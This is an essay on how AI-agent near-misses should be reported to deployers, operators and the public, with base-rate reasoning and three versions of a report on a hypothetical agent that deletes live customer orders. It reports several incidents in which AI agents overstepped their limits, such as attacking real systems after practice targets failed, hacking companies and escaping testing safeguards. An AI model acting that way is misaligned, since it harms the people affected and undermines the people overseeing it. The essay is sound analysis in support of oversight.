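A failure count is most useful alongside the number of uses in which the error could have occurred and somebody checked whether it had. Anthropic's July report counts incidents in 6 of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", or one run in 23,500. But the risk in a run with a working connection depends on how many runs had one. If only 600 did, the rate among them was one in 100.

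Sandman thinks readers also need to know how often near-misses turn into accidents. Otherwise, each near-miss can look like evidence that accidents are unlikely. Most companies that use AI agents probably don't know this ratio for their own agents, and would have to pool their records to estimate it.

Operators most need to know the conditions that produce an error, because they can act on them. Several of the incidents published in 2026 share a condition: the agent could not do its task as set, and it turned to a live system. Hoefer reports that the model which applied for US visas turned to the real government form after the practice copy failed to load. In two of Anthropic's three July incidents, Claude couldn't reach its practice target and attacked a real one. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website had an impossible task.

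An operator could respond by reading an agent's commands more carefully whenever the agent reports that something is missing or out of reach. However, this pattern comes from four cases, and there are no figures on how often agents meet such an obstacle and stop.

Any condition that a report gives for a failure has to be something the operator can see before approving a command. "The model misjudged its surroundings" explains an error but doesn't help the operator predict the next one. As in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, such an explanation could also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

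### One deletion, reported three ways

Suppose an operator tells the database agent to clear a test database that a colleague has since renamed. The agent can't find it, picks the closest name and deletes the live customer orders. A deployer who wanted to reassure its staff could write:

> On Tuesday the database agent deleted the customer orders by mistake. Staff caught the error quickly and restored everything within half an hour, and no customer noticed. The agent has carried out 1,240 deletions this year, and this is the first to cause a problem.

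A deployer who wanted to show the danger could write:

> On Tuesday the database agent deleted all of the company's customer orders. A reviewer had approved the command, and the company has no backup. The orders survived only because an engineer had copied them the night before for another purpose. On most other days the company would have lost them permanently.

A report with both sets of facts is longer:

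> On Tuesday at 09.14 the database agent deleted the live customer orders instead of test data. It could not find the test database named in its instructions and chose the closest name. No safeguard stopped it, because a reviewer had approved the command and the company has no backup. The 48,000 orders would probably have been lost permanently if an engineer had not happened to copy them the night before. Staff noticed at 09.31, restored the orders by 09.41 and warned operators at 10.00. They have since checked 310 of this year's other deletions, picked at random. Four had the wrong target but did no harm, and all four were among the 20 in the sample that followed a "database not found" message. Until nightly backups are running and the team has tested a restore, we recommend that operators read every deletion that follows this message and continue reading one in ten of the others.

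All three reports are accurate. A reader of the first would put the agent's error rate at one in 1,240, but the random check suggests about 16 in 1,240. A reader of the second learns how exposed the company was but not when the error is likely to recur. That reader may start reading every command or stop using the agent.

Operators can use the third report to decide which commands to read. At the same rates, about 80 of the next 1,240 deletions will follow the message, and about 16 of those will be errors. If operators read those 80 and a tenth of the rest, 196 commands in all, they should find nearly all the errors. If they read 196 commands at random, they would find two or three. They still need to check a tenth of the deletions without the message in case the pattern is wrong. Finding no errors in 290 such deletions is compatible with an error rate of about 1% among them, which would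 mean about a dozen errors in the next 1,160.

Operators may not respond this way. Stressing the danger may only cancel the reassurance, and the third report also mentions the quick recovery. Sandman advises playing down how well people coped. That might make staff more careful this time, but if they later learned what the report had left out, they would have reason to doubt the next one. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* (2020), Robin Dillon-Merrill suggests telling people who escaped harm what could have happened, which doesn't require leaving anything out.

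The closest experiments on wording tested descriptions of the system rather than reports of near-misses. Manne (2025), in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*, reports that users forgave a small mistake more easily if they had heard the AI described as competent, but lost trust after a major one however the AI had been described. Li and colleagues' driving experiment also varied the description of the system's reliability. A company with enough operators could compare the three reports by sending each to a random third of them and recording which deletions they read afterwards. A good report would make them read more of the deletions that follow the message, but not many more of the others.

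### Who needs to know what

A developer, a deployer and a newspaper reader can't all use the same report.

| Who receives the report | What they need | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers, from the developer | What the agent did, the model version and settings, the conditions, the counts, and any logs from their own systems | Other customers' names |
| Operators, from the deployer | What to check and for how long, whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, and whom to tell if it happens again | Most of the technical investigation |
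| The public, from both | The kind of error, its severity and frequency, how long it went unnoticed, and whether the fix worked | Details that would help an attacker |

Developers should give deployers the most detailed reports because they have the most information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have full documentation of their systems and know which tools they have connected to them, but have little incentive to share some of what they find. Developers may also be the only ones who can see a pattern across customers. If a system wrongly deletes one file for each of ten customers, each customer will probably think it was a freak accident. The developer can recognise the fault only if the customers report the deletions, and only the customers know whether they recovered the file from a planned backup or a private copy.

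A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email to a public inbox could have gone unread. Lion Air's safety report similarly waited for office hours, and the aircraft took off again in the meantime. Developers and deployers could exchange on-call contacts before anything goes wrong.

The public can't check an agent's commands, so it needs evidence about the companies. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* proposes telling people what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. Some details have to stay private. In October, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses and partly at their request. These are fair reasons to withhold names, but not dates or counts. Waiting to disclose a failure until a journalist asks is harder to defend. Fischer and Presta write that Google took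 nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Objections

Operators who receive too many reports may stop reading them, just as Anthropic's testers became less careful after many permission requests. A deployer can avoid much of this by sending operators a report only when it changes what they should check. In a month with twenty refused deletions and one failure avoided only by luck, operators might get one message about the avoided failure and a short summary of the refusals. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, likewise discusses separate roles for mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

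Somebody has to decide which near-misses matter, and airlines failed to learn from the ones that didn't look dangerous. The first wrong deletion after a "database not found" message may look like a typing error. Someone would have to read the minor cases together, perhaps once a month, to notice what they have in common.

A frank report could also drive people away from a useful agent, as many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned the better forecaster after seeing it make mistakes. Naming the conditions under which the agent fails should help, because an operator who distrusts it only after one kind of message can keep using it for everything else. Advance information did not deter the drivers in the simulator. Letting operators correct the agent's work should also help, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' later research.

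This reply is weakest after a serious failure. Manne quotes Sanjukta Das Smith of the University at Buffalo, who says that after a major mistake "no amount of positive framing can recover" users' trust. Some operators would also be right to leave, because a deployer that doesn't know what causes the error and still has no backup can't honestly tell them the agent is safe to use.

Lawyers may object that a candid report is evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer thinks such records could help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. A first report might therefore help a company show that nobody had seen the problem before, but it would also make a second failure foreseeable. This gives the company a strong reason either to fix the fault or to avoid recording it.

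Saying little also has risks. After OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Casar's second letter to Anthropic repeated a question that the company had not addressed in its first response. Legal protection would be better than saying little. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigations of near-misses under a no-blame principle, and GovAI wants trials of safe harbours for AI developers. Without such protection, a careful lawyer will still advise a short report. Deployers can leave questions of fault out of their messages to operators, but even an instruction to check certain deletions shows that the company knew about the problem.

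Companies may also use near-miss reports to advertise their safety. Anthropic presented three commands that its auto mode had blocked as successes, and its July report ended with "cautious optimism" after contrasting its incidents with OpenAI's. Companies can also make themselves look better by choosing what to blame. Johannes Klingebiel of Media Lab Bayern, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, complained that saying OpenAI's model "went rogue" moved the blame from the company to the model. In its first account, Anthropic blamed the test setup more than its model, though it also accepted responsibility for the fixes.

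A caught error is evidence that a safeguard works, and a company should be free to say so. But the number of errors caught means little without the number missed. Companies can measure both by planting a known number of errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, and the company decides which results to publish. An outside reviewer such as METR, which agreed to examine Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, can check for selective reporting only if the company also shares the cases it didn't publish.
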